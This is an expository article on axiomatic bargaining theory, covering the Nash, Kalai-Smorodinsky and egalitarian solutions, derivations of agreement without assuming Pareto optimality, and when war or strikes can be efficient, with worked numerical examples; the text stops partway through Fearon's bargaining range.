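# Disagreement points and conflict in axiomatic bargaining theory

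## The bargaining problem and three solutions to it

Axiomatic bargaining theory is a branch of game theory concerned with which agreement two or more parties should or will reach, given the agreements open to them and what each gets if they fail to agree. Most later work still uses the model that John Nash set out in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). That model represents a failure to agree only as a pair of payoffs, called the disagreement point, whether the failure is a lost sale, a strike or a war.

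Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates the model with a tariff dispute. The European Union and a candidate country are negotiating the rate that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union during its accession. The candidate wants a high rate and the Union wants a low one. If they cannot agree, the accession process ends and the old tariff stays in force. Kıbrıs assumes that both sides prefer accession at any tariff to that outcome, so both lose if the talks fail.

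### From a dispute to a pair (S, d)

To analyze this dispute using Nash's approach, an analyst lists every possible agreement, works out what would happen without one, and estimates how much each party values each of these outcomes. The rest of the analysis uses only these values. The feasible set S contains every pair of utilities (x, y) that the parties can reach by some agreement, with x for party 1 and y for party 2. The disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) is the pair of utilities they get if they reach no agreement. Together, S and d form a bargaining problem, written (S, d). Theorists usually assume that S is closed and bounded (so that best points exist), that d lies in S, and that some point of S is better than d for both parties.

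Two negotiations with the same S and the same d count as the same problem, even if one is about tariffs and the other about a border. Theorists call this property welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to it. Nash idealised the parties as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. He considered only cases where neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which rules out threats.

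### Utility and lotteries

The numbers in S are utilities as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced them in the 1940s, which measure a person's preferences by the gambles the person would accept. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, the utility of B is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

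Nash lists the assumptions that make this work. The person can rank any two lotteries, the ranking is transitive and has no jumps, and replacing one prize in a lottery by an equally good one leaves the lottery equally good. A utility function u then exists with the property

u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B),

so that a lottery is worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The origin and the unit remain arbitrary. If u represents someone's preferences, so does au + b for any a above 0, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature. A bargain that gives party 1 a gain of 6 and party 2 a gain of 3 therefore does not make party 1 twice as well off in any sense that the theory recognises.

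If the parties can agree on lotteries, S is also convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Kıbrıs mentions a couple deciding between the park and the cinema. Suppose the park is worth (4, 1) to them and the cinema (1, 4). Agreeing to toss a fair coin is then worth (2.5, 2.5), the midpoint of the line between the two, and biased coins give the other points on that line. Disagreement can be one of the outcomes of a lottery, as in Kıbrıs's model of the accession talks, where S includes the payoffs from gambles between accession at some tariff and the collapse of the process.

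### Efficiency and individual rationality

We use one numerical problem throughout. Let S be the set of all (x, y) with 0 ≤ x ≤ 8, y ≥ 0 and x + 2y ≤ 12, and let d = (0, 0). The corners of S are (0, 0), (8, 0), (8, 2) and (0, 6). Along the sloping edge from (0, 6) to (8, 2), party 1 loses two units of utility for each unit party 2 gains.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, when no feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other. It is weakly Pareto-optimal when no feasible outcome is better for both. For example, the point (8, 1) on the vertical edge of S is weakly Pareto-optimal because party 1 already has its maximum, so no feasible change can help both parties. But it is not efficient, because moving to (8, 2) helps party 2 and leaves party 1 equally well off. The efficient outcomes are the points on the sloping edge.

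An outcome is individually rational when it gives each party at least its disagreement payoff. This is desirable because an agreement needs the consent of both parties, while either can bring about the disagreement point d by refusing. In an exercise in Housman's *The Bargaining Problem* (2025), pairs of students have four minutes to agree in writing on how to split $10 and a bag of chocolate. If they fail, student A receives $4 and student B receives nothing, so student A has no reason to sign an agreement she values below $4.

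In the standard example, d is so low that every point of S is individually rational. Efficiency and individual rationality together therefore allow every agreement on the sloping edge, from one that gives party 1 nothing to one that gives it 8, so choosing among them requires another criterion.

### Nash's axioms and the product of gains

A bargaining solution is a rule f that assigns to every bargaining problem (S, d) one point of S, written f(S, d). Nash started from properties that a reasonable rule should have and proved that only one rule has them all. These properties are now usually stated as four axioms.

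- Pareto optimality: the parties do not settle for an outcome that they could improve on. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both in S, with x′ ≥ x and y′ ≥ y and at least one of these strict, then f(S, d) is not (x, y).
- Symmetry: if nothing in the problem distinguishes the parties, they get the same. If (y, x) is in S whenever (x, y) is, and d₁ = d₂, then f₁(S, d) = f₂(S, d).
- Scale invariance: a change in the origin or unit of a party's utility changes the solution only by the same conversion. If S′ and d′ result from replacing every (x, y) by (a₁x + b₁, a₂y + b₂), with a₁ and a₂ above 0, then fᵢ(S′, d′) = aᵢ·fᵢ(S, d) + bᵢ for each party i.
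- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if the chosen outcome stays available when other options disappear, it is still chosen. If S′ is a subset of S and f(S, d) is in S′, then f(S′, d) = f(S, d).

Nash used only the weak form of Pareto optimality, and he did not list scale invariance as an assumption because it followed from his treatment of utility. He interpreted symmetry as equal bargaining skill. He defended IIA by arguing that if two people would agree on a point as the fair bargain in a large set, they should be willing to agree beforehand to ignore every option outside some smaller set that contains it. They would then face the smaller problem, and its solution would be the same point.

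The one rule that satisfies all four axioms is the Nash solution. It is the individually rational point of S that maximises the product of the gains,

(x − d₁)(y − d₂).

In the standard example, the solution must lie on the sloping edge, where y = (12 − x)/2. The product xy is then x(12 − x)/2, which is largest at x = 6. The Nash solution is therefore (6, 3), with a product of 18.

The same example can be used to show why the solution maximizes a product. If we measure party 1's utility in units of 6 and party 2's in units of 3, the point (6, 3) becomes (1, 1) and the constraint x + 2y ≤ 12 becomes u + v ≤ 2. Without the cap on party 1, the feasible set is the triangle of all non-negative (u, v) with u + v ≤ 2. This triangle is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality force the solution to be (1, 1). Restoring the cap removes some options but not (1, 1), so by IIA the solution does not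 change. Scale invariance then converts it back to (6, 3).

The same steps work for any convex S, because once we choose units that put d at the origin and the Nash solution at (1, 1), no point of S can lie above the line u + v = 2. Suppose S contained a point (1 + a, 1 + b) with a + b > 0. By convexity, S would also contain the point a small fraction ε of the way from (1, 1) to it, where the product of gains is 1 + ε(a + b) + ε²ab. For small ε this exceeds 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. So S fits inside a symmetric set with (1, 1) on its edge, and by IIA the solution to S is also (1, 1). *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth 1977) shows that individual rationality can replace Pareto optimality in the proof.

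Nash's example is a barter without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each object has a utility for each of them. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack everything except the box and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gives up objects worth 8 to him and receives objects worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. Comparing the two gains has no meaning within the theory, because the units of utility are arbitrary.

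Attitudes to risk do affect the result, because utility functions reflect them. In the accession talks, let the tariff t range from 0 to 1, with disagreement worth 0 to both sides. If the Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate is instead risk-averse, with utility √t, it ranks the tariffs exactly as before, but the product of the two utilities, (1 − t)√t, is now largest at a tariff of 1/3. Kıbrıs reports that, in general, a party does better under the Nash solution when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

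Without symmetry, the other axioms allow for unequal bargaining power. The weighted Nash solutions maximise (x − d₁)^p · (y − d₂)^(1 − p), where p is party 1's share of the bargaining power. The standard example gives (7.2, 2.4) when p = 0.6.

### Two rivals

Most of the controversy has been about IIA. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance and put a different condition in its place. Their solution depends on what each party could hope for. Let a₁ be the most that party 1 can get in any feasible outcome that leaves party 2 with at least d₂, and define a₂ likewise. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient point at which

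(x − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (y − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂),

so that each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the standard example a₁ = 8 and a₂ = 6, so the solution lies on the line y = 3x/4. Putting this into x + 2y = 12 gives 2.5x = 12, hence x = 4.8 and y = 3.6. Each party gets 60% of the most it could have hoped for.

They replace IIA with individual monotonicity. If new options appear and the most that party 1 could hope for stays the same, party 2 must not end up with less, and the same holds with the parties exchanged. The Nash solution violates this condition. If S is shrunk to the set with corners (0, 0), (0, 6), (4, 4) and (8, 0), the Nash solution is (4, 4). The full S contains all of these options and more, and the most each party could hope for is still 8 for party 1 and 6 for party 2. Its Nash solution is (6, 3), so the added options leave party 2 one unit worse off.

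The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also behaves oddly if the cap of 8 on party 1's utility is removed and S expands to the full triangle x + 2y ≤ 12.

| Feasible set, with d = (0, 0) | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners (0, 0), (0, 6), (4, 4), (8, 0) | (4, 4) | (4.57, 3.43) | (4, 4) |
| S, the standard example | (6, 3) | (4.8, 3.6) | (4, 4) |
| S without the cap of 8 on x | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | (4, 4) |

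The Kalai-Smorodinsky column shows a violation of IIA when read upwards from the triangle to S. The solution of the triangle is (6, 3), which is still available in S, yet the solution of S is (4.8, 3.6). Whether that is a fault depends on whether unchosen options may support a party's claim. Party 1 could hope for 12 in the triangle but only 8 in S, and someone who thinks that such hopes matter in a negotiation will find the change natural.

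The egalitarian solution in the last column comes from Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. It is the best agreement that gives the parties equal gains over d, which means the largest point of S with

x − d₁ = y − d₂.

With x = y the constraint is 3x ≤ 12, and the solution is (4, 4). It satisfies symmetry, IIA and a stronger kind of monotonicity, which requires that neither party loses when S grows and d is fixed. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lacks this property, since party 2's payoff drops from 3.6 to 3 when the cap on party 1 is removed.

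The egalitarian solution gives up scale invariance. If party 2's utility is measured in units half as large, every y doubles. Equal gains now lie at (6, 6), which is (6, 3) in the old units, so the agreement changes even though neither party's preferences have. Using the solution therefore requires a basis for equating a unit of one party's utility with a unit of the other's. The solution can also fall short of full efficiency. If the cap on party 1 were 3 instead of 8, equal gains would mean (3, 3), although (3, 4.5) would be feasible and would leave party 1 no worse off.

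### What a solution leaves open

Each of the three solutions can be read as normative or predictive. On the normative reading, the solution is the agreement an arbitrator should choose, and the axioms are standards of fairness and good sense. On the predictive reading, it is the agreement the parties will reach, and the axioms are claims about how they behave. Nash leaned towards the predictive reading, since he defined a solution as the satisfaction each person should expect from the situation, though he also spoke of fair bargains.

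Pareto optimality can be read as a standard for an arbitrator or as a prediction about negotiators. An arbitrator who chose an outcome that both parties could improve on would be doing the job badly, whether or not the parties then obeyed. As a prediction, the axiom means that rational negotiators do not stop while an improvement is available. It therefore rules out disagreement by assumption whenever some agreement is better than d for both.

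The model also leaves out the negotiation itself. A solution maps a problem (S, d) to an outcome without specifying offers, deadlines or an order of moves. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, contrasts this with models of alternating offers, which assume a specific procedure. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described two ways to derive a solution, one from axioms and one from a model of the negotiation as a game in its own right. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, present later theories of the second kind that model time explicitly.

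A solution also gives no probability that the parties will fail to agree. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), by contrast, each party chooses how tough to be, and more toughness raises the risk of breakdown. The parties split the surplus evenly, as Nash's axioms require in a symmetric problem, but one can also calculate the risk of breakdown. Nash covered the step from the solution to an actual agreement in a single sentence, assuming that the two, "being rational, would simply agree to that anticipation".

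## What the axioms imply when agreement is not assumed

Nash assumed Pareto optimality, and his other axioms alone may allow very inefficient outcomes. We can test this by dropping Pareto optimality and finding which rules satisfy the remaining axioms. Thomson and Lensberg (1989), in *Truncated Egalitarian and Monotone Path solutions*, call this sensitivity analysis and apply it to one axiom after another.

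Driesen (2016), in *Truncated Leximin solutions*, explains why efficiency in particular should be tested this way. Disputes without an outside arbitrator often end inefficiently, because agreement comes late or because the parties do not know each other's utilities. If many rules satisfy the remaining axioms once efficiency is dropped, the solution depends heavily on an axiom that may be false of such disputes. If only a few implausible rules satisfy them, the solution is robust.

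The Nash solution does well on this test. Only one further rule survives, the disagreement solution, which selects d in every problem.

### Roth's shrinking argument

Roth replaced Pareto optimality with strict individual rationality, which requires that each party get more than its disagreement payoff. Neither condition implies the other. In the standard example, (0, 6) is efficient but gives party 1 no gain over d, while (1, 1) gives both parties a gain but is far from efficient. Roth describes individual rationality as the more elementary requirement. Each party can meet it alone by refusing any deal that is no better than d, whereas reaching an efficient deal requires both parties.

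His theorem is that the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, scale invariance, IIA and strict individual rationality. Most of the proof shows that such a rule never selects an inefficient point. To show this, we first put d at (0, 0) and ignore any outcome that leaves a party below d. We also assume that the parties can throw utility away, so that whenever S contains a point, it contains every non-negative point below it. Roth adds these points where they are missing, which changes nothing because none of them is efficient.

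1. Suppose the rule selects an inefficient point z = (z₁, z₂). By strict individual rationality, z₁ and z₂ are both above 0.
2. Since z is inefficient, S contains a point t that is at least as good for both parties and better for one.
3. Let a = z₁/t₁ and b = z₂/t₂. Neither number exceeds 1, and at least one is below 1.
4. Multiply all of party 1's utilities by a and all of party 2's by b. Every point of the new set S′ lies at or below a point of S, so S′ is a part of S.
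5. The same conversion turns t into z, so S′ still contains z.
6. By IIA, the rule must select z from S′. By scale invariance it must select (az₁, bz₂), which is a different point. No rule can do both.

The selected point is therefore efficient, and Nash's theorem then implies that the rule is the Nash solution. The six steps do not use symmetry, so a rule that favours one party but satisfies the other three conditions must also select an efficient point.

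The halfway rule, which selects the midpoint between d and the Nash solution, illustrates the argument. In the standard example it selects (3, 1.5). The rule is symmetric and scale-invariant, and it gives both parties a gain. Halving both utility scales produces a feasible set with corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 1) and (0, 3), which lies inside the old one. The point (3, 1.5) is still available, on the sloping edge x + 2y = 6, so IIA requires it to remain the outcome. But halving the scales only changes the units, so scale invariance requires the outcome to be (1.5, 0.75). The halfway rule selects (1.5, 0.75) and therefore violates IIA.

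The same contradiction arises if the rule stops closer to the Nash solution. A rule that gives each player 99% of the Nash gains selects (5.94, 2.97). Multiplying both players' utilities by 0.99 produces a smaller set whose Nash solution is that point. IIA then requires the rule to select (5.94, 2.97) again, but scale invariance requires it to select a point 1% lower for each player.

When d is a strike or a war, the halfway rule can be interpreted as negotiations that break down with probability 1/2, since an equal chance of the Nash agreement and d gives an expected payoff of (3, 1.5). So the theorem excludes rules under which negotiations break down with some fixed probability between 0 and 1, however small.

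### The rule that never agrees

Strict individual rationality is a strong assumption because it guarantees that the parties do better than d in every problem. Roth writes in a footnote that the theorem still holds under the usual weak form, which allows them to end up at d, as long as the rule does not select d in every problem. Symmetry, scale invariance, IIA and weak individual rationality therefore leave two rules, the Nash solution and the disagreement solution.

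The shrinking argument does not rule out the disagreement solution, because step 6 requires z and (az₁, bz₂) to be different points, and they are the same when z is (0, 0). Disagreement is also always available, so removing other options never changes the outcome, and the rule gives the parties equal payoffs whenever d does.

It is less obvious why no rule can agree in some problems and fail in others. Roth's footnote gives no proof, but there is a short one. Suppose a rule selects d in the standard example. Since d remains feasible in every smaller problem, the rule must select d there too, by IIA. If we measure utility in large enough units, the feasible set of any other problem fits inside S, so the rule selects d in the rescaled problem. By scale invariance, it also selects d in the original problem. The rule therefore fails in every problem.

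That leaves rules that never select d but sometimes give the whole gain to one party. Suppose a rule selects (z₁, 0) with z₁ above 0. Choose units that turn this point into (1, 0) and make (0, 1) feasible. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) lies inside the feasible set and contains the selected point, so by IIA the rule also selects (1, 0) from the triangle. But the triangle is symmetric, so the symmetry axiom requires equal payoffs, which is a contradiction. A rule that selects a point other than d in even one problem must therefore give both parties a gain in every problem, and Roth's theorem applies.

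The axioms thus rule out partial failure but not total failure. Ruling out total failure as well requires assuming only that, in at least one problem, the rule leaves one party better off than d.

Several researchers later looked for the weakest axiom that could replace Roth's strict individual rationality. Anbarci and Sun (2011), in *Weakest collective rationality and the Nash bargaining solution*, propose an axiom weaker than both Roth's and weak Pareto optimality, and they show that combining it with symmetry, scale invariance and IIA still yields the Nash solution. Rachmilevitch (2015), in *A characterization of the asymmetric Nash solution*, uses a condition weaker than Roth's but stronger than Anbarci and Sun's, drops symmetry, and obtains the weighted Nash solutions.

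*Nash bargaining with (almost) no rationality* (2015), also by Rachmilevitch, derives the same solutions from a more intuitive condition, together with IIA, scale invariance and continuity (small changes in S do not make the outcome jump). The condition requires that whenever both parties can have their best outcome at once, they take it. This excludes the disagreement solution. If a rule selected d when the parties' interests conflicted, then by IIA it would also select d from any rectangle inside the feasible set with a corner at d. But both parties can have their best outcome in such a rectangle, so the condition rules out d. Given the other axioms, assuming that people cooperate when their interests do not conflict therefore implies that they always reach agreement.

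### How much rests on IIA

Whether this counts as deriving efficiency depends on how one interprets IIA. Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, sorts Nash's axioms into two kinds. Symmetry and scale invariance keep the outcome from depending on information that is not in the model. Pareto optimality and IIA both assume some collective rationality, as if the parties were a single decision-maker ranking outcomes. On this view, dropping Pareto optimality but keeping IIA retains a good part of the assumption of collective rationality.

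The usual objection to IIA is that unchosen options may support a party's claim. Lensberg and Driesen both trace this objection to Luce and Raiffa. If we remove every agreement that gives party 2 more than 3 from the standard example, the Nash solution stays at (6, 3), and 3 is now the most party 2 can get. Lensberg accepts IIA as a norm for collective choice but doubts that it describes the strategy of bargaining.

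Those who prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for this reason also cannot use Roth's argument. Consider a rule that stops halfway between d and the Kalai-Smorodinsky point, which is (2.4, 1.8) in the standard example. It is symmetric and scale-invariant, it gives both parties a gain, and it satisfies individual monotonicity, the condition that Kalai and Smorodinsky put in place of IIA. Yet it gives them only half of what they could have gained. With Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms, efficiency must therefore be assumed unless some other condition replaces it. Driesen mentions that Rachmilevitch has found such conditions.

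Another derivation reaches the same pair of rules without IIA, but it requires a model in which the number of parties can vary. Suppose three firms agree on how to share the profits of a joint venture. If two of them would get different payoffs by holding the third firm's payoff fixed and dividing the rest by the same rule, one of them has a reason to reopen the talks. John Harsanyi introduced a condition that rules this out for pairs. Lensberg extended it to subgroups of any size and named it multilateral stability. He regards it as a form of individual rationality, since it rests on what one dissatisfied party would do.

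Lensberg showed that multilateral stability can replace IIA in deriving the Nash solution, provided that symmetry is strengthened to anonymity, which requires that the outcome not depend on the parties' names. He also assumed efficiency only for one-person problems, where it means that someone choosing alone takes the best available option. If all payoffs but one are held fixed, the remaining party faces a one-person problem, and stability requires the rule to give that party the same payoff there as in the original agreement. Since that payoff is the best available in the one-person problem, nobody could have received more in the original agreement without a loss to someone else.

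The halfway rule fails this test as well. It gives the parties (3, 1.5). If party 2's payoff is held at 1.5, party 1 could have anything from 0 to 8. Someone choosing alone would take 8, and a rule that always stops halfway would give party 1 a payoff of 4, but party 1 received 3.

Lensberg and Thomson (1988), in *Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution without Pareto-Optimality*, then removed efficiency altogether, including its one-person form. Again, this adds only the disagreement solution. The result is harder to dismiss as an oddity of IIA because two quite different conditions lead to it. The one-person case also shows how strange the disagreement solution is, because a person gets nothing even when there is nobody to bargain with.

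Rachmilevitch (2021), in *No individual priorities and the Nash bargaining solution*, weakens Roth's assumptions in another way. His condition, for two parties, is that the selected payoffs must be equal if swapping them would also give a feasible outcome. The Nash solution (6, 3) satisfies this because (3, 6) is not feasible, while the halfway point (3, 1.5) violates it because (1.5, 3) is feasible. Symmetry and IIA together imply the condition. To see why, suppose a rule selects (a, b) when (b, a) is also feasible, and consider the smaller set of outcomes whose swapped versions are feasible too. By IIA the rule still selects (a, b) from this set, and since the set is symmetric, a must equal b. Rachmilevitch shows that this condition and scale invariance yield the Nash solution if the rule never selects d.

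### Waste without scale invariance

Scale invariance is just as important to the result. Suppose a rule gives the parties equal gains, as the egalitarian solution does, but stops when each has gained 2. In the standard example it selects (2, 2), although (4, 4) is feasible. The rule is symmetric, gives both parties a gain, and satisfies IIA. If (2, 2) remains feasible after other options are removed, the rule still selects it. If the parties cannot both gain 2, the rule coincides with the egalitarian solution, which satisfies IIA.

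| Rule, with d = (0, 0) | Outcome in S | Outcome with both scales halved | Scale invariance | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3) | (3, 1.5) | yes | yes |
| Halfway to Nash | (3, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.75) | yes | no |
| Equal gains, capped at 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | no | yes |
| Disagreement | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | yes | yes |

When the scales are halved, (2, 2) lies on the sloping edge and the capped rule is efficient. Its waste therefore depends on the size of the stakes. The parties realize all the available gains in small disputes but leave most of them unrealized in large ones. The cap has to be stated in a fixed unit of utility, so a scale-invariant rule cannot have one, because it must treat disputes that differ only in scale the same way.

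Thomson (1983), in *Truncated Egalitarian and Monotone Path Solutions*, assumes symmetry, IIA, continuity and that nobody already present gains when someone joins without bringing any resources. With more than two parties, every rule that satisfies these four axioms is an equal-gains rule with a cap, which may depend on the number of parties and may be infinite. With two parties, some other rules also satisfy them.

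Driesen finds the same pattern for the leximin solution, which first raises the payoff of the worst-off party as far as possible, then that of the next worst-off, and so on. Anonymity, individual monotonicity and multilateral stability single out this solution when combined with Pareto optimality. Without Pareto optimality, they allow a capped version of it for every possible cap. Driesen does not think these capped versions are obviously implausible, so he concludes that the leximin solution may be unsuitable where nobody can guarantee efficiency.

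A weak form of scale invariance, which Driesen calls homogeneity, is enough to remove the caps. It requires that if both parties' utilities are multiplied by the same number, the outcome is multiplied by that number too. Adding it to his three axioms leaves only the leximin solution and the disagreement solution, so the choice is again between complete efficiency and complete failure. But homogeneity means that people behave the same way whatever is at stake, and Driesen concedes that this need not be true. Full scale invariance, combined with the same three axioms, also excludes the leximin solution and leaves only the disagreement solution.

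### Consistent rules and actual negotiators

Driesen thinks it safe to exclude the disagreement solution by assumption, since he cannot see when rational bargainers would behave that way. The rule is absurd as a description of how people behave in all their dealings, but rejecting it does not show that a particular negotiation will succeed. The axioms compare the outcomes that one rule assigns to different problems. Two negotiators who settle in March and strike in October follow none of the surviving rules, but they may still be rational. Since each party can veto any agreement, as Roth notes in *Axiomatic Models of Bargaining* (1979), two parties who make mismatched demands can end up at d even though both would have preferred many of the available agreements.

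The theorem also cannot be used to argue from consistency to agreement without a reason to believe that the parties are consistent. Two parties whose talks break down half the time, whatever the talks are about, violate IIA, as the halfway rule does. To satisfy it, they would have to always reach agreement once the feasible set shrank to half its size, and nothing in the idea of rational bargaining explains why losing options would make them so much better at agreeing. An observer who thinks that breakdowns happen at some steady rate should conclude that these parties violate IIA.

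The argument has more force for an arbitrator, who decides many cases and can fairly be expected to apply one standard to all of them. Suppose she accepts symmetry, scale invariance and IIA, and never leaves anyone below d. If she improves on d for even one party in one case, she is committed to the Nash solution in every case.

In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) found experimental support for efficiency, symmetry and IIA. Driesen cites an older experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which subjects compared their utilities with each other's, contrary to Nash's assumption. If people do make such comparisons, scale invariance is a doubtful description of how they bargain, and Roth's theorem cannot explain why they reach efficient agreements when they do.

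## When conflict can be part of a Pareto-optimal outcome

Suppose that bargaining ends efficiently, either because Nash's other axioms imply it or because the parties negotiate well. It then seems to follow that the parties never end up in a war or a strike. This argument has two premises.

1. Some feasible agreement is better for both parties than conflict.
2. The outcome of the bargaining, which may be a lottery, is Pareto-optimal.

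If some agreement is better for both parties than conflict, a Pareto-optimal outcome leads to conflict with probability zero. To prove this, suppose the outcome is a lottery that leads to conflict with probability q. Conflict is worth (w₁, w₂), and the better agreement is worth (b₁, b₂). A lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its prizes, so if the parties carried out the better agreement whenever they would have fought, party 1 would gain q(b₁ − w₁) and party 2 would gain q(b₂ − w₂). If q were above 0, both gains would be positive, and the original lottery would not be Pareto-optimal.

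In the standard example, suppose (0, 0) represents a strike, and the parties reach the Nash agreement (6, 3) with probability 0.9 and strike otherwise. Their expected payoffs are (5.4, 2.7). Replacing the strike with the agreement (4, 4) raises them to (5.8, 3.1). Even a poor agreement of (1, 1) would raise them to (5.5, 2.8).

A Pareto-optimal outcome can include conflict only if no feasible agreement is better for both parties than conflict. Private information can cause this, but it can also happen when both parties have the same information.

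Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a costly war is always inefficient ex post (looking back), since both sides would have been better off with the same final result and no fighting. But nobody knows the result in advance, so to avoid the war, the parties need an agreement that is worth more to each of them ex ante (beforehand) than the gamble of fighting. If no such agreement exists, war can be Pareto-optimal ex ante. Political scientists used to think this happened often. On this conventional view, which Fearon criticises, the leaders on both sides wanted many of the wars they fought because there was no settlement that both preferred.

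### A prize that cannot be divided

Suppose two parties want a prize that only one of them can have, such as a throne, and that it is worth 1 to each. If they fight, each wins half the time, and the fighting destroys a fifth of the prize's value, so conflict is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. The possible payoffs are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Conflict is Pareto-optimal among these three outcomes because either peaceful outcome leaves one party without the prize, and that party would do better by fighting.

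This changes if the parties can agree to toss a coin for the prize and abide by the result. Their expected payoffs are then (0.5, 0.5), which is better for both than fighting. The same is true of any lottery that gives party 1 the prize with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

Fearon considers indivisibility a possible cause of war but not a very convincing one. Most disputes involve several issues, and the winner can compensate the loser with money or with concessions elsewhere. Lotteries are another option, and Mafia families have apparently used them to allocate construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and in principle the two candidates could have alternated. Domestic conventions made that unworkable, so Fearon attributes the difficulty to politics rather than to the throne being inherently indivisible.

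Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisibility never explains a war by itself. If party 1 wins with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction k of the prize, war is worth p(1 − k) to party 1 and (1 − p)(1 − k) to party 2. A lottery with the same odds and no fighting is worth p and 1 − p, which is more for both. The same holds for parties who like risk. Suppose a share x of a territory is worth x² to each party. An equal division is then worth only 0.25 to each, and no division gives both 0.4, but a coin toss for the whole territory is worth 0.5 to each.

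The toss has to be binding, because once the coin has landed, the loser has nothing and could still get 0.4 by fighting. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a trial only if the losing side cannot go to court afterwards. He therefore classifies indivisibility as a commitment problem, in which the parties would like to make an agreement but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it.

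So "efficient" can mean two things. An outcome is efficient among all outcomes if no agreement or lottery would be better for one party and at least as good for the other, assuming that the parties would carry it out. It is efficient among enforceable agreements if no agreement or lottery that the parties would actually keep is better in this way. Fighting over the throne is inefficient in the first sense, but efficient in the second if nobody can enforce the toss.

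### Solutions when lotteries are unavailable

Without lotteries, S is not convex, and Nash's axioms can contradict each other. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) gives an example with three outcomes: disagreement at (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). The set is symmetric, so a rule that selects a single outcome must give the parties equal payoffs, and only disagreement does. Symmetry would then make each party give up at least 0.9 to avoid a 0.1 difference in payoffs, which violates Pareto optimality.

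*An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) describes a trade-off on non-convex sets between a unique solution and full efficiency, and accepts weak Pareto optimality to keep uniqueness. Peitler instead lets a solution select several outcomes, as does *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025). He keeps Pareto optimality and scale invariance, applying them to every selected outcome, and imposes four other axioms.

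- No benefit of randomisation: an outcome that the rule selects when lotteries are unavailable is still among those it selects when they become available.
- Convexity: if S is convex and the rule selects two outcomes, it also selects every lottery between them.
- Weak symmetry: if S is symmetric, so is the set of selected outcomes.
- Weak IIA: if options disappear but some selected outcomes remain, the rule selects exactly those, provided that the best payoff each party could hope for has not changed.

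Only the relative utilitarian solution satisfies all six. It scales each party's utility so that disagreement is worth 0 and the party's best outcome is worth 1, then selects the outcomes with the largest total utility. In the standard example it maximises x/8 + y/6, which gives (8, 2).

The first axiom comes from expected utility theory. An arbitrator who evaluates lotteries by that theory values a coin toss at the average of its two results, so she cannot prefer the toss to both of them. When two people want one indivisible item, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions require that preference, because they select the toss over either direct award. Peitler considers a randomising device that destroys the item with probability c and otherwise assigns it fairly. Both solutions select the device for any c below 1, whereas the relative utilitarian solution never selects it when c is above 0.

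A fight that each side wins half the time can serve as a lottery over the prize. Suppose that a stalemate is worth (0, 0) and that the parties can agree either to give the prize to one of them, which is worth (1, 0) or (0, 1), or to fight for it, which is worth (0.4, 0.4). The product of gains is 0.16 for the fight and 0 for either award, so the Nash solution selects the fight. The sum of gains is 0.8 for the fight and 1 for either award, so the relative utilitarian solution gives the prize to one of them.

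This advice suits an arbitrator but helps little when either party can start a war by refusing. The disagreement point is then (0.4, 0.4), and giving the prize outright to one party leaves the other with less than 0.4. Peitler's theorem does not cover such problems, because it assumes that no outcome is worse than disagreement for anyone and that each party can gain in at least one outcome. Under these assumptions, disagreement is never efficient. The theorem does apply if the parties can use lotteries and we ignore outcomes that give either party less than 0.4. The relative utilitarian solution then selects every lottery that gives party 1 the prize with a probability from 0.4 to 0.6.

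Some theorists would rather keep the coin toss as a matter of fairness and give up expected utility for group decisions. Peitler thinks the toss appeals to us for reasons the problem leaves out. It protects against biased arbitrators and breaks ties, and people may mind losing less if they had a public chance of winning.

### Beliefs that do not match

A prize that the parties can divide in any proportion normally leaves room for a settlement even without lotteries. In Fearon's model, x is the share that goes to state A and 1 − x the share that goes to state B. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B in the same units. If both are neutral towards risk, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both therefore prefer peace at any share between

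p − c_A and p + c_B.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the total cost of the war. If A wins with probability 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. Risk aversion tends to widen the range, because fighting is a gamble.

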